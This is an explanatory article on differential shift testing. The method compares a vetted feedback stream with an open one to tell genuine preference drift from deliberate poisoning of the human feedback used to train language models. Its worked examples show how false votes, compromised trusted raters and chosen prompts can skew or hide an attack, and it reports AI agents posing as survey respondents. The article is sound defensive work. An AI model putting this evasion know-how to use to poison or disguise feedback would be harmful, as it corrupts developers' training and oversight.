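# Differential shift testing: comparing trusted and open preference feedback to tell drift from poisoning

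## Why a change in feedback can mean two different things

When the human judgements used to train an AI system appear to change, people may have changed their minds, or someone may be submitting false feedback to influence what the system learns. Differential shift testing is a statistical method that developers can use to distinguish these cases. It compares feedback collected over the same period from a large source open to anyone and a small group of people whom the developer has checked. A genuine change in taste should affect both sources, while false feedback should mainly affect the open one.

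### How feedback trains a language model

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually relies on comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The win rate of a response, or of a kind of response, is the share of comparisons it wins.

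Comparisons usually train a reward model, a second language model altered so that its output is a single score for a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability that people prefer A depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 0.2 gives A about 55%, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The developer then has the language model write many responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

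Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert's derivation shows that DPO rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it depends in the same way on who cast the votes.

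A thumbs-up click rates a single response instead of comparing two. Developers can train on such ratings directly, with algorithms designed for them, or train a classifier to predict whether a user would click and use its prediction as a score. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such classifiers for its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team found clicks too biased for direct reinforcement learning because users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so it used the thumbs-up classifier only to help rank candidate responses for the training set. OpenAI, by contrast, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in reinforcement learning for an April 2025 ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew, according to its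 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Whichever route the developer takes, a false vote has the same effect on training as an honest one, unless something removes it first.

### One rise, two causes

Preference drift and poisoning can produce the same numbers in feedback data. Preference drift is a change over time in what honest people prefer. Poisoning is deliberately false feedback, submitted to change what a system learns.

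Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons a month between short and long answers. Short answers win 5,000 of them in March and 5,500 in April, so their win rate rises from 50% to 55%. Users may have grown familiar with the assistant and now want less explanation. It is also possible that honest users are still evenly divided, and that 1,000 of April's votes come from an attacker who always picks the short answer. The 9,000 honest votes would then give short answers 4,500 wins, and the attacker's votes would bring the total to 5,500. The poisoned fraction, meaning the share of this feedback that is false, would be 10%. In either case, a reward model trained on April's votes would learn the same lead of 0.2 for short answers.

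A careless attacker may leave other traces, such as hundreds of new accounts voting within the same minute, but a careful one will not. Any analysis of the suspect data also has limits. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) point out in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that if half the data is real and the other half is a copy of it with the average shifted, nothing in the data can show which half is real.

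*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a related limit for an AI agent that remembers one user's preferences. When a new statement contradicts the agent's memory, the user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document the agent read. The limit applies to any rule that relies only on the channel the statement came through and the time since the old preference was last confirmed. Against a worst-case attacker, the rule's rate of accepting planted statements plus its rate of rejecting genuine ones is at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how different the two kinds of statement can be forced to look. An attacker who imitates genuine statements perfectly brings δ to 0, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing.

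A developer who accepts every change will learn from attackers, and one who rejects every surprising change will go on serving preferences that users no longer hold. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that an attacker can aim for either outcome. Injecting false data in a quiet period can force a system to adapt to a change that never happened. Injecting contrary data during a real change can slow or cancel the adaptation, so rejecting surprising changes is not automatically safe.

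Hossain and colleagues measured this trade-off in 480 test conversations. A memory that favoured recent statements adopted 85.7% of genuine changes, but 51.6% of poisoning attempts against it succeeded. Filtering statements by their source cut successful poisoning to 20.0%, but only 74.1% of genuine changes were adopted. Their own learned system did better than the filter on both measures, adopting 83.5% of genuine changes and letting 11.5% of poisoning attempts succeed. However, poisoning succeeded 24.7% of the time when the attacker had a copy of the system and adapted to it. The tension between the two errors also applies to pooled votes, but the percentages do not, because the experiments tested a single user's memory on largely synthetic conversations.

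### Adding a trusted stream

The developer lacks information from outside the suspect data. Differential shift testing provides it by keeping two streams of feedback separate. The open stream is feedback from any user, such as votes and thumbs-up clicks. The trusted stream is a smaller set from people whose identity and good faith the developer has checked.

Suppose the developer in the example also collects 1,000 trusted comparisons a month, and that their win rate was also 50% in March. The trusted win rate should rise to about 55% in April if tastes have really changed, but stay near 50% if an attacker is manipulating only the open stream. A window is a period over which the developer pools feedback, in this case March or April, and a stream's shift is the change in its win rate from the earlier window to the later one. The test uses the differential shift, D, which is the open stream's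 shift minus the trusted stream's. D should be close to 0 points under drift and close to 5 points under this attack.

The trusted stream is most useful as a check on the larger open stream. Training on the trusted stream alone would be expensive. Lambert estimates that serious collection of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A small panel will also miss many of the topics and users that the open stream covers.

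The comparison assumes that, without an attack, honest preferences would shift by the same amount in both streams. Much of the difficulty in running the test and believing its result comes from this equal-drift assumption.

### Chance, and the words for it

Even with no attack and no drift, D will almost never be exactly zero, because a different sample of people would have voted slightly differently. The **standard error** is the typical size of this chance variation in an estimate. For a win rate of 50%, it is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent comparisons and 0.5 points with 10,000. The trusted stream is smaller, so it contributes most of the noise in D.

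A **confidence interval** is a range calculated from the standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a 50% win rate from 1,000 comparisons has an interval from 46.9% to 53.1%. If the developer collected new comparisons many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. In early trials by Nie and colleagues at Meta, three successive model versions each appeared to increase user engagement, but the trials were small and some of the 95% intervals included zero, so those results were also compatible with no increase.

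The **null hypothesis**, the claim that a test tries to refute, is here that the true differential shift is 0 points. The developer raises an alarm when the observed D would be improbable under that hypothesis. The developer chooses how improbable D must be, and this choice sets the **false alarm rate**, the share of tests that raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. At the customary 5%, a developer who tests once a week and is never attacked should expect two or three alarms a year.

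**Power** is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a differential shift of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means missing one such shift in five. In the example, with 10,000 open and 1,000 trusted comparisons in each window and a 5% false alarm rate, the power to detect a true differential shift of 5 points is only about 57%. The test would miss about 43 of 100 attacks like the one above, so with these sample sizes, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the feedback is honest.

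Rejecting the null hypothesis establishes, within the stated error rate, that the trusted and open feedback streams diverged. Poisoning would explain that, but so would two honest groups whose tastes changed at different speeds.

### Where the parts come from

The subtraction used in the test has long been used in economics, where it is called difference-in-differences. The best-known example is a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in both states in February and again in November. They used Pennsylvania's change to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase, so they could attribute any further change in New Jersey to the law. In differential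 shift testing, the open stream corresponds to New Jersey and the trusted stream to Pennsylvania. However, Card and Krueger knew that the law had changed, and when, and wanted to measure its effect, whereas a developer sees a possible effect and has to infer whether there was an attack.

Economists call their version of the equal-drift assumption "parallel trends". The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that the assumption allows the two groups to start from quite different levels. This helps here because checked contributors will rarely have the same tastes as the general public. The baseline gap, which is the difference between the two streams' win rates in the earlier window, is not a problem in itself. But trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. If the trusted win rate goes from 50% to 60% and the open one from 80% to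 90%, both have risen by 10 points, but on the Bradley-Terry scale the score lead has grown twice as much in the open stream. When the baseline gap is large, the choice of scale can therefore determine whether the two streams appear to have changed by different amounts.

Two-sample tests are used to judge whether two sets of observations differ by more than chance would produce. Computer scientists who work on data streams have long used them to detect drift. One 2007 method that Korycki and Krawczyk survey tests whether the proportions in an older and a newer window of results are equal. Such detectors monitor a single stream and treat any change as genuine. Korycki and Krawczyk set out to fix this weakness while still using one stream. They train a neural network to reconstruct recent data, treat poor reconstruction of new data as a sign of drift, and modify the training to limit the influence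 of corrupted examples. Their method relies on poisoned data being a small part of the stream and recognisably different from genuine data, so an attacker who patiently imitates genuine data remains a problem.

Charikar and colleagues formalized the idea of using a small checked sample to make sense of a large doubtful one. In their semi-verified model, a learner receives a large dataset of which only an unknown part is real, together with a few verified points from the same source as the real part. They expect the number of verified points needed to choose among m candidate answers to grow only with the logarithm of m. A few points are enough when the candidates are far apart, but reliably telling a win rate of 50% from one of 55% takes hundreds of comparisons even in the simplest case.

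A targeted search of papers posted since June 2025 found no trial of the complete test on language-model feedback, so the case for it rests on how its parts have performed and on a few close analogues. One analogue is Meta's twelfth chat model. Nie and colleagues tracked how often their reward models scored a new version's responses above the old version's, separately for conversations from the public and from internal testers. For version 12, the win rate rose to 70.7% on public traffic, where successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%, and fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. In live use, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, dropped by 2.9%. The team now treats a wide divergence between the two win rates as a warning. However, the votes in this case came from reward models, and the cause was developers optimizing too hard against an imperfect score, not an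 attack.

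## Building a trusted stream that can be compared with the open one

A trusted stream is useful only if it keeps the attacker out and its members' tastes change at the same pace as those of honest open users. Strict vetting helps with the first condition but can make the second less likely to hold, because the people who pass it are rarely representative of a chatbot's users.

### What "trusted" can mean

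Calling a contributor trusted can mean that they are a real person with a single account, answer in good faith, are competent to judge the responses, or have no connection with the attacker. Passing a check for one of these properties is weak evidence of the others.

Identity is the easiest to check, but developers can read too much into a passed check. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a platform that pays people to help train AI models and verifies their identity when they sign up. A man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an account using the details of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident, and claimed to get ten working accounts a day this way. Others offered to do the tasks on someone else's verified account for a share of the pay. Outlier told the reporters that it also monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts.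 A check at sign-up can confirm that a person exists, but the developer needs further checks during the work to know who is voting.

Good faith and competence are harder to check because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. A developer therefore cannot mark an unusual vote as wrong, but can catch people who are not reading by planting a few comparisons in which one response is plainly broken.

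Careless voting can hide genuine change. Suppose a share c of the trusted votes are coin flips in both windows. A genuine shift of s points then appears in the trusted stream as (1 − c)s. If c is 20% and tastes shift by 5 points, the trusted win rate moves by only 4. If the open voters are all attentive, D is then 1 point even without an attack. The effect cancels if both streams contain the same share of coin flips.

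Careless votes can lean the same way, so a developer should not assume that they average out. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) studied people who rush through paid surveys without trying to answer truthfully. In a survey just after the 2024 US election, respondents who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers reported voting for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points. In an earlier study about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of these respondents simply name the winner.

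An attacker inside the trusted stream is a more serious problem. Suppose honest tastes are steady and a kind of response has an honest win rate w. If the attacker casts a share p of the later open votes and a share g of the later trusted votes, always for that kind of response, then

D = (p − g)(1 − w).

In the earlier example, p was 10% and w was 50%, which gave a D of 5 points. If the attacker also casts 10% of the trusted votes, D falls to 0 and the attack looks like drift. The attacker needs 1,000 false votes in the open stream but only 100 in the trusted one. If each trusted rater judges 50 pairs, two compromised accounts can cast those 100 votes.

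### Where to find trusted people

An employer knows who its staff are, so an outside attacker would struggle to join them. But staff follow the product closely and may hear about changes before the public does, so their preferences can change at different times from the public's. At Meta, as described earlier, internal and public traffic produced opposite results for one chat model with no attacker involved. Staff feedback is better suited to quickly rechecking an alarm than to being the main trusted stream.

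Paid annotators can supply skills that few users have, such as fluency in a rare language or knowledge of medicine. They usually follow written guidelines, and changing these between windows can shift the trusted votes without affecting the open ones. The developer should freeze the guidelines or instead ask annotators which response they would rather receive.

The choice of supplier matters too. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. Companies that recruit and manage their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that gather respondents from many sources, and they were also cheaper once the researchers counted only data of adequate quality. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

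A standing panel, in which the same people vote in every window, makes it easier to confirm who is voting and needs fewer comparisons for the same precision. Its weakness is that it doesn't reflect changes in the open stream's users. If thousands of newcomers who like short answers join in April, the win rate of short answers will rise in the open stream without any poisoning, but it won't change in a panel recruited in March.

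### Drawing at random from open users

The developer can instead verify a random sample of the people who vote in the open stream and use their feedback as the trusted stream. This is the best support available for the equal-drift assumption. On average, honest people in a random sample have the same preferences as all honest open users in both March and April, so their average shift is also the same. The standard error accounts for differences due to chance. If the trusted stream comes from staff, annotators or volunteers, the developer has to argue that their tastes would have changed by the same amount as users' tastes.

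The sample should represent votes rather than accounts. If a tenth of users cast half the votes, a random draw of accounts would give them about a tenth of the places, although half the votes behind the open win rate are theirs. Drawing votes at random and inviting the people who cast them avoids this problem. A fresh draw in each window also picks up newcomers.

Refusals can undo all this. Suppose a share a of the honest people invited agree to verification, and that their tastes shift by s_A points while the tastes of those who refuse shift by s_R. The open stream contains both groups and the trusted stream only the first, so without an attack

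D = (1 − a)(s_R − s_A).

If 49% agree, and tastes shift by 3 points among them and 7 among the others, D is about 2 points. A steady difference in taste between the groups is harmless because it only adds to the baseline gap. But if the mix of people who agree changes, perhaps because news of a data leak makes privacy-conscious users less willing, the trusted win rate can move even if no one's tastes change.

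The 49% comes from Mercer's survey, which asked 11,114 US adults for a name and address to match against a database of registered voters. The people who refused appeared to be the better respondents. Saying yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions suggests that someone agrees regardless of the question, and only 3% of those who refused did so, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. Keeping only matched respondents therefore made the data worse, while less intrusive checks improved it.

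| Screening method in Mercer's survey | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of an answer listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions, such as whether the person has visited the International Space Station | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated screening before the survey | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Match to voter database | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

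Unpaid chatbot users have less reason to lie about who they are than Mercer's respondents, who answered surveys for small rewards. A developer should still ask for the least intrusive proof that would stop an attacker, and keep a record of refusals. The people invited were already voting in the open stream, so the developer can compare the earlier votes of those who agreed and those who refused. If the two groups shifted by different amounts in quiet months, refusals are probably distorting D.

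### A survey that diverged from a random sample

Surveys of churchgoing in Britain provide a real case of two streams moving apart. The Bible Society, a British charity, commissioned surveys from the polling company YouGov, whose respondents sign up to take part. In those surveys, the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compares such findings with the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects households at random from a list of postal addresses. In that survey, the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same years. If we treat the random sample as the trusted stream, D is 4 − (−3), or 7 points.

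YouGov checked its data when the finding first attracted attention and found no methodological problem. After further scrutiny, it checked again with better tools and found fraudulent respondents. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* quotes the company as saying that they made "a few points difference to the key result". Comparison with an outside sample had pointed to a problem that the first review missed, but it could not identify a motive. YouGov reported fraud but did not describe any campaign to exaggerate churchgoing. Some of the 7 points may also have had other causes, since the surveys covered slightly different areas and used different wording.

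The fraud was concentrated in groups that pollsters find hard to reach. The survey had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity, and each false respondent has a larger effect on a group's results when the group has few genuine ones. A developer who sets quotas for rare languages or professions should check those parts of a trusted panel most closely.

### When raters ask a chatbot

A paid rater can pass an identity check and still leave the judgement to an AI model. The trusted win rate then partly reflects the model's judgements. It may stay flat while people's preferences change, which would make genuine drift look like an attack. It may also jump because the model's developer released an update.

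In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing annotators a model's suggested labels shifted their own labels strongly towards the suggestions. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster.

Estimates of how often paid participants use AI without permission vary widely. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of surveyed participants from one research platform reported using it to help with written answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably had not written themselves, despite measures to deter this.

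Researchers disagree more sharply about AI agents that complete whole surveys. The ten-platform study flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but 1% or fewer on every other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a panel account on their own. Commercial interests also complicate the debate, because Prolific built the detector used in the ten-platform study and employs one of Rothschild's co-authors.

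Standard attention checks will not reliably show whether trusted votes come from people or AI. The AI respondent that Westwood (2025) built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* passed 99.8% of them over 6,000 trials. Keystroke records are little help, because a comparison takes a single click. The prevalence studies looked at surveys, so the rate of AI use among people who compare chatbot responses could be higher or lower. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates the risk as greatest in tasks with a lot of writing and lower where researchers supervise participants or vet their identity. A developer could supervise some of the trusted raters and compare their votes with the rest. The developer could also have several AI models judge the same pairs and track whether the trusted votes are moving towards the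 models' choices.

### Showing both streams the same material

Open users write their own prompts and judge whatever the current model produces, and both can change between windows. Suppose short answers win 60% of comparisons about coding and 45% of the rest. If coding grows from a third of prompts in March to two thirds in April, the open win rate rises from 50% to 55%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody has poisoned the data. If trusted raters are still judging March's prompts, their win rate stays at 50% and D is 5 points, just as in the attack. A model update can have the same effect if the new version writes better short answers and the trusted raters are still judging the old version's answers.

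To make the two streams comparable, the developer can store the prompt and both responses from every open comparison, then give trusted raters a random sample from each window. The raters should see the stored responses, because a model often responds differently to the same prompt. The order of the two responses should be random in both streams, because order can affect which one people choose. In Mercer's survey, 43% of people chose one answer to a question about immigration when that answer was listed first, and 34% chose it when it was listed second.

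Trusted raters will sometimes misjudge what another person's prompt was asking for. If they do so equally often in both windows, this mostly adds to the baseline gap. Some prompts will be too private to show to anyone else, and the developer should leave these out of both streams when computing D.

Attackers choose their prompts too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. With suitable prompts, an attacker could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer, and so know when to vote for it. Trusted raters who receive such prompts will judge the answers honestly, so the false votes will still show up in D. However, an attacker could submit many prompts on which the favoured response deserves to win. This would raise both win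 rates and leave D near 0, so the developer should track the mix of prompts separately.

Fresh samples keep the two streams comparable, but if both streams shift, the developer can't tell from those samples whether tastes or the material changed. To find out, the developer needs trusted raters to judge some of the same pairs in both windows.

### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used repeated pairs to measure how steady people's preferences are. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Each time, the researchers randomised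 the order of the features and the patients' positions so that people would not remember the pairs.

The team measured response instability, or how often participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair. It averaged between 6% and 20%. Participants reversed their answers more often on pairs with harder trade-offs.

They also measured model instability. For each participant, they fitted a simple statistical model to the choices made in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random new pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Unstable participants were also harder to predict. For one kind of model trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those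 stable on both.

Individuals can reverse their choices without causing drift. If ten people in a hundred switch from A to B and ten others switch from B to A, the win rate stays the same. Repeating a pair within a session lets the developer estimate ordinary inconsistency, since tastes rarely change in a few minutes. Repeating it across windows shows whether more people switch in one direction than the other.

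Participants who answered the repeated pairs most consistently also tended to use simpler rules in later sessions, relying more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these participants were tired or had worked out what they thought. In either case, so much practice could shift a standing panel's answers when open users' answers have not shifted. Comparing new members with experienced ones would help detect this.

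Each session included two attention checks, in which one patient would gain no extra years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. Of 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed all their checks. A developer should set the rule for excluding people before looking at D and apply it identically to both windows, because a stricter rule in April could create a shift by itself.

The study lost far more people to dropout. Only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five, although the series lasted little more than a week. At that rate, a developer who wants 1,000 raters to last for three sessions would need to recruit about 3,500. Dropout distorts the comparison in the same way as refusals if the tastes of people who leave are changing differently from those of people who stay. One safeguard is to recompute the trusted shift using only people who voted in both windows,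 and to check whether those who left had been voting differently from those who stayed.

Keswani and colleagues also suggest that an AI system should adapt when people reach a new view through reflection, but not when they are tired or distracted, and they note that choices alone rarely reveal the reason for a change. Differential shift testing has the same problem. If fatigue affected both streams equally, D would be near 0, yet the developer might still not want to train on the new votes. Asking trusted raters to explain their choices would help, although participants are most tempted to use AI for written answers. The percentages may not carry over to chatbots, since the participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients over a matter of days.

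### Starting early and keeping the results private

The test needs a trusted win rate from before the suspected change, which a developer can't collect afterwards. People shown March's stored responses in April will judge them with April's tastes. The comparison of church surveys was possible only because the random survey was already running in 2018. Collecting trusted feedback through several windows with no suspected change also shows a developer how much D usually varies, though the equal-drift assumption may fail later even if it held in those windows.

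The trusted results should stay private while the test is in use. An attacker who could see them might wait for a genuine shift and exaggerate it, or concentrate on topics that the trusted raters rarely judge. The raters' names should also stay private, because an attacker who knows them can try to bribe the raters or buy their accounts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, poisoning succeeded about twice as often when the attacker could practise against a copy of the defence.

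Secrecy makes the test's results harder for outsiders to believe. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the ten-platform study's claims, because Prolific had not made its detector available to outside researchers. A developer who reports an attack based on private votes could face the same complaint. To make the report easier to trust, the developer can publish the sampling and exclusion rules in advance and let an independent auditor see the votes in confidence.

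## Computing the test from four win rates

The calculation needs the number of comparisons and the number of wins in each stream and each window. Suppose a developer tracks how often short answers beat long ones and finds this:

| | Earlier window | Later window | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stream | 52,000 of 100,000 (52%) | 58,000 of 100,000 (58%) | +6 points |
| Trusted stream | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,020 of 2,000 (51%) | +1 point |

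The differential shift is

D = (open after − open before) − (trusted after − trusted before) = (58 − 52) − (51 − 50) = 5 points.

### The standard error of D

A win rate p from n independent comparisons has a variance, or squared standard error, of p(1 − p)/n. Chance affects each of the four win rates separately, so their variances add up even though D subtracts some of the rates from others:

SE(D) = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ + p₄(1 − p₄)/n₄ ].

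The two open win rates contribute about 0.05 squared percentage points to the variance of D, and the two trusted ones contribute about 2.50. The square root of the total, 2.55, is the standard error, about 1.6 points. Dividing D by its standard error gives a z of about 3.1. If the true differential shift were zero, chance would produce a z at least this far from zero in fewer than 2 tests in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for D runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points.

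Suppose the developer had collected only 400 trusted comparisons per window, with 200 wins in the first and 204 in the second. The win rates and D are unchanged, but the standard error is about 3.5 points and z is 1.4. The 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 11.9 points, so the result is undecided, compatible both with no differential shift and with one more than twice as large as the estimate. More open votes would barely help. Even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error in the original example only from 1.60 to 1.58 points.

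The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but votes by the same person tend to resemble each other. As a result, 2,000 votes from 40 raters carry less information than 2,000 votes from 2,000 raters, and the formula usually gives too small a standard error. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for any pattern of resemblance among one person's votes. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, caution that it is reliable only when both groups contain many clusters (here, people). If a standing panel votes in both windows, the developer should calculate each rater's change and estimate the trusted shift's standard error from how much those changes vary.

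Even a correct standard error covers only chance variation in the votes. In *Compositional Difference-in-Differences*, Boussim (2025) used millions of votes to estimate how early voting affected the Democratic share in the 2008 US presidential election. Boussim compared Maryland and New Jersey, which had introduced early voting before the election, with Pennsylvania and New York. The estimated effect was 0.92 points, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99. When Boussim allowed the gap between the two pairs of states to vary as much as it had in the elections from 1992 to 2004, the range widened to 0.70 to 1.20. A developer with a very large trusted stream could likewise get a narrow interval for D while the equal-drift assumption remained in doubt.

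A developer can also translate D into a poisoned fraction. Suppose that poisoning caused all of D, that every false vote backed short answers, and that none of the false votes entered the trusted stream. The honest open win rate in the later window would then have been 58 − 5 = 53%. Long answers won 42% of the later open votes, so the poisoned fraction is

D / (D + 42) = 5/47, or about 11%.

The ends of the confidence interval give about 4% and 16%. Jun and Lee (2024) use the same ratio in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* to estimate the share of people a message persuaded, among those who would not otherwise have done what it urged.

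### Why the baseline gap cancels

The open stream started 2 points above the trusted one. To see why this does not matter, write t for the earlier trusted win rate, b for the baseline gap, d for the drift that both groups share, and a for the change that false votes add to the later open win rate. The four win rates are then

- open before: t + b
- open after: t + b + d + a
- trusted before: t
- trusted after: t + d

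The open shift is d + a and the trusted shift is d, so D equals a. Simpler comparisons don't isolate a. Comparing the streams only in the later window gives 58 − 51 = 7 points, which includes the 2-point baseline gap. Looking only at the open stream gives 6 points, which includes the 1 point the trusted stream also gained.

The cancellation requires b to stay the same, which is the equal-drift assumption in another form.

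The same algebra cancels any effect that an attack already had in the earlier window. If false votes raised the open win rate by 5 points in both windows, D would be 0 because the increase would be part of the baseline gap. If the attack began partway through the earlier window, and raised the open win rate by 2.5 points in that window and 5 points in the later one, D would be only 2.5 points. When the developer suspects a starting date, the earlier window should end well before it.

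### The same test as a regression

Statistical software can produce D directly. The developer gives each comparison a row with three entries: whether the short answer won (1 or 0), whether the vote came in the later window (*late*, 1 or 0) and whether it came from the open stream (*open*, 1 or 0). An ordinary linear regression then fits

win = α + ζ·late + θ·open + β·(late × open).

The last term is an interaction, which applies only to open votes in the later window. In the example, α is 50% (the earlier trusted win rate), ζ is 1 point (the trusted shift), θ is 2 points (the baseline gap), and β is 5 points (D). Roth and colleagues note that the regression also works when different people take part in each period. It also makes it easy to cluster the standard errors by person.

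Logistic regression has the same four terms but applies them to the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·late + β₂·open + β₃·(late × open).

Here β₃ is the open stream's shift in log-odds minus the trusted stream's. In the example it is 0.243 − 0.040, or about 0.20, with a standard error of 0.064 and a z of 3.2. *On not testing the foreign-language effect* (Wickelmaier, 2015) uses this equation to compare two effects and reports e^β₃, the ratio of odds ratios, which is 1 when the effects are equal. In the example, the odds of a short-answer win rose by a factor of 1.27 in the open stream and 1.04 in the trusted one, so the ratio is 1.22, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 1.39.

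Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal the difference in their scores. A β₃ of 0.20 therefore means that a reward model fitted to the open votes would increase the score lead of short answers by 0.20 more than one fitted to the trusted votes would.

### Percentage points or log-odds

The linear version tests whether the two streams shifted by the same number of percentage points, and the logistic version tests whether they shifted by the same amount in log-odds. The choice barely matters in the running example, because both versions predict an honest open win rate of 53.0% in the later window.

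The choice of scale matters far more in the earlier case, where the trusted win rate goes from 50% to 60% and the open one from 80% to 90%. With the sample sizes of the running example, D is exactly 0 points, but the log-odds difference is 0.41 and z is 6.2, a much stronger alarm than in the running example.

Jun and Lee derive an exact formula for the disagreement. Let o be the earlier open win rate, t the earlier trusted one and t′ the later trusted one. The log-odds prediction for the later open win rate minus the percentage-point prediction is

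(o − t)(t′ − t)(1 − o − t′) / [o·t′(1 − t) + (1 − o)(1 − t′)t].

In this example, equal drift in log-odds predicts an open win rate of 85.7%, while equal drift in percentage points predicts 90%. The formula gives the difference as 0.3 × 0.1 × (−0.4) / 0.28, or −4.3 points. The difference is zero if there is no baseline gap, if the trusted stream does not shift, or if o and t′ add up to 100%.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove a related result for outcomes such as wages. Equal trends hold on every scale essentially only if the groups are as good as randomly assigned, if nothing changes over time, or if the population is a mixture of these two cases. Their theorem concerns rescaling each person's outcome, which makes no difference to a vote with two possible values, whereas the difficulty here comes from rescaling the win rate. Random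 assignment still helps for a similar reason, since drawing trusted raters at random from open users should leave little baseline gap.

There are good arguments for measuring shifts in log-odds rather than percentage points. Percentage points can produce impossible predictions, as in an example from *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023). If the comparison group goes from 20% to 80% and the other group starts at 70%, an equal shift in points would take it to 130%. An equal shift in log-odds would take it to about 97%. The same number of points can also be a modest shift near 50% and a large one near 0% or 100%. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* points out that going from 50% to 55% is about the same change in log-odds as going from 10% to 12%. Boussim adds that if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, equal shifts in log-odds mean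 that the relative appeal of the options changed equally in both groups.

That reason weakens when a win rate pools people with very different tastes. Boussim notes that if the mix of tastes differs between groups or changes over time, equal changes in appeal may not produce equal shifts in the pooled log-odds. Percentage points are also easier to explain and convert directly to a number of false votes.

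Jun and Lee use percentage points as their main scale and also report log-odds. A developer can do the same, as long as the main scale is chosen before anyone looks at the later window. If the two scales lead to different conclusions, the verdict depends on whether equal drift in percentage points or equal drift in log-odds is more plausible, and more votes will not settle that.
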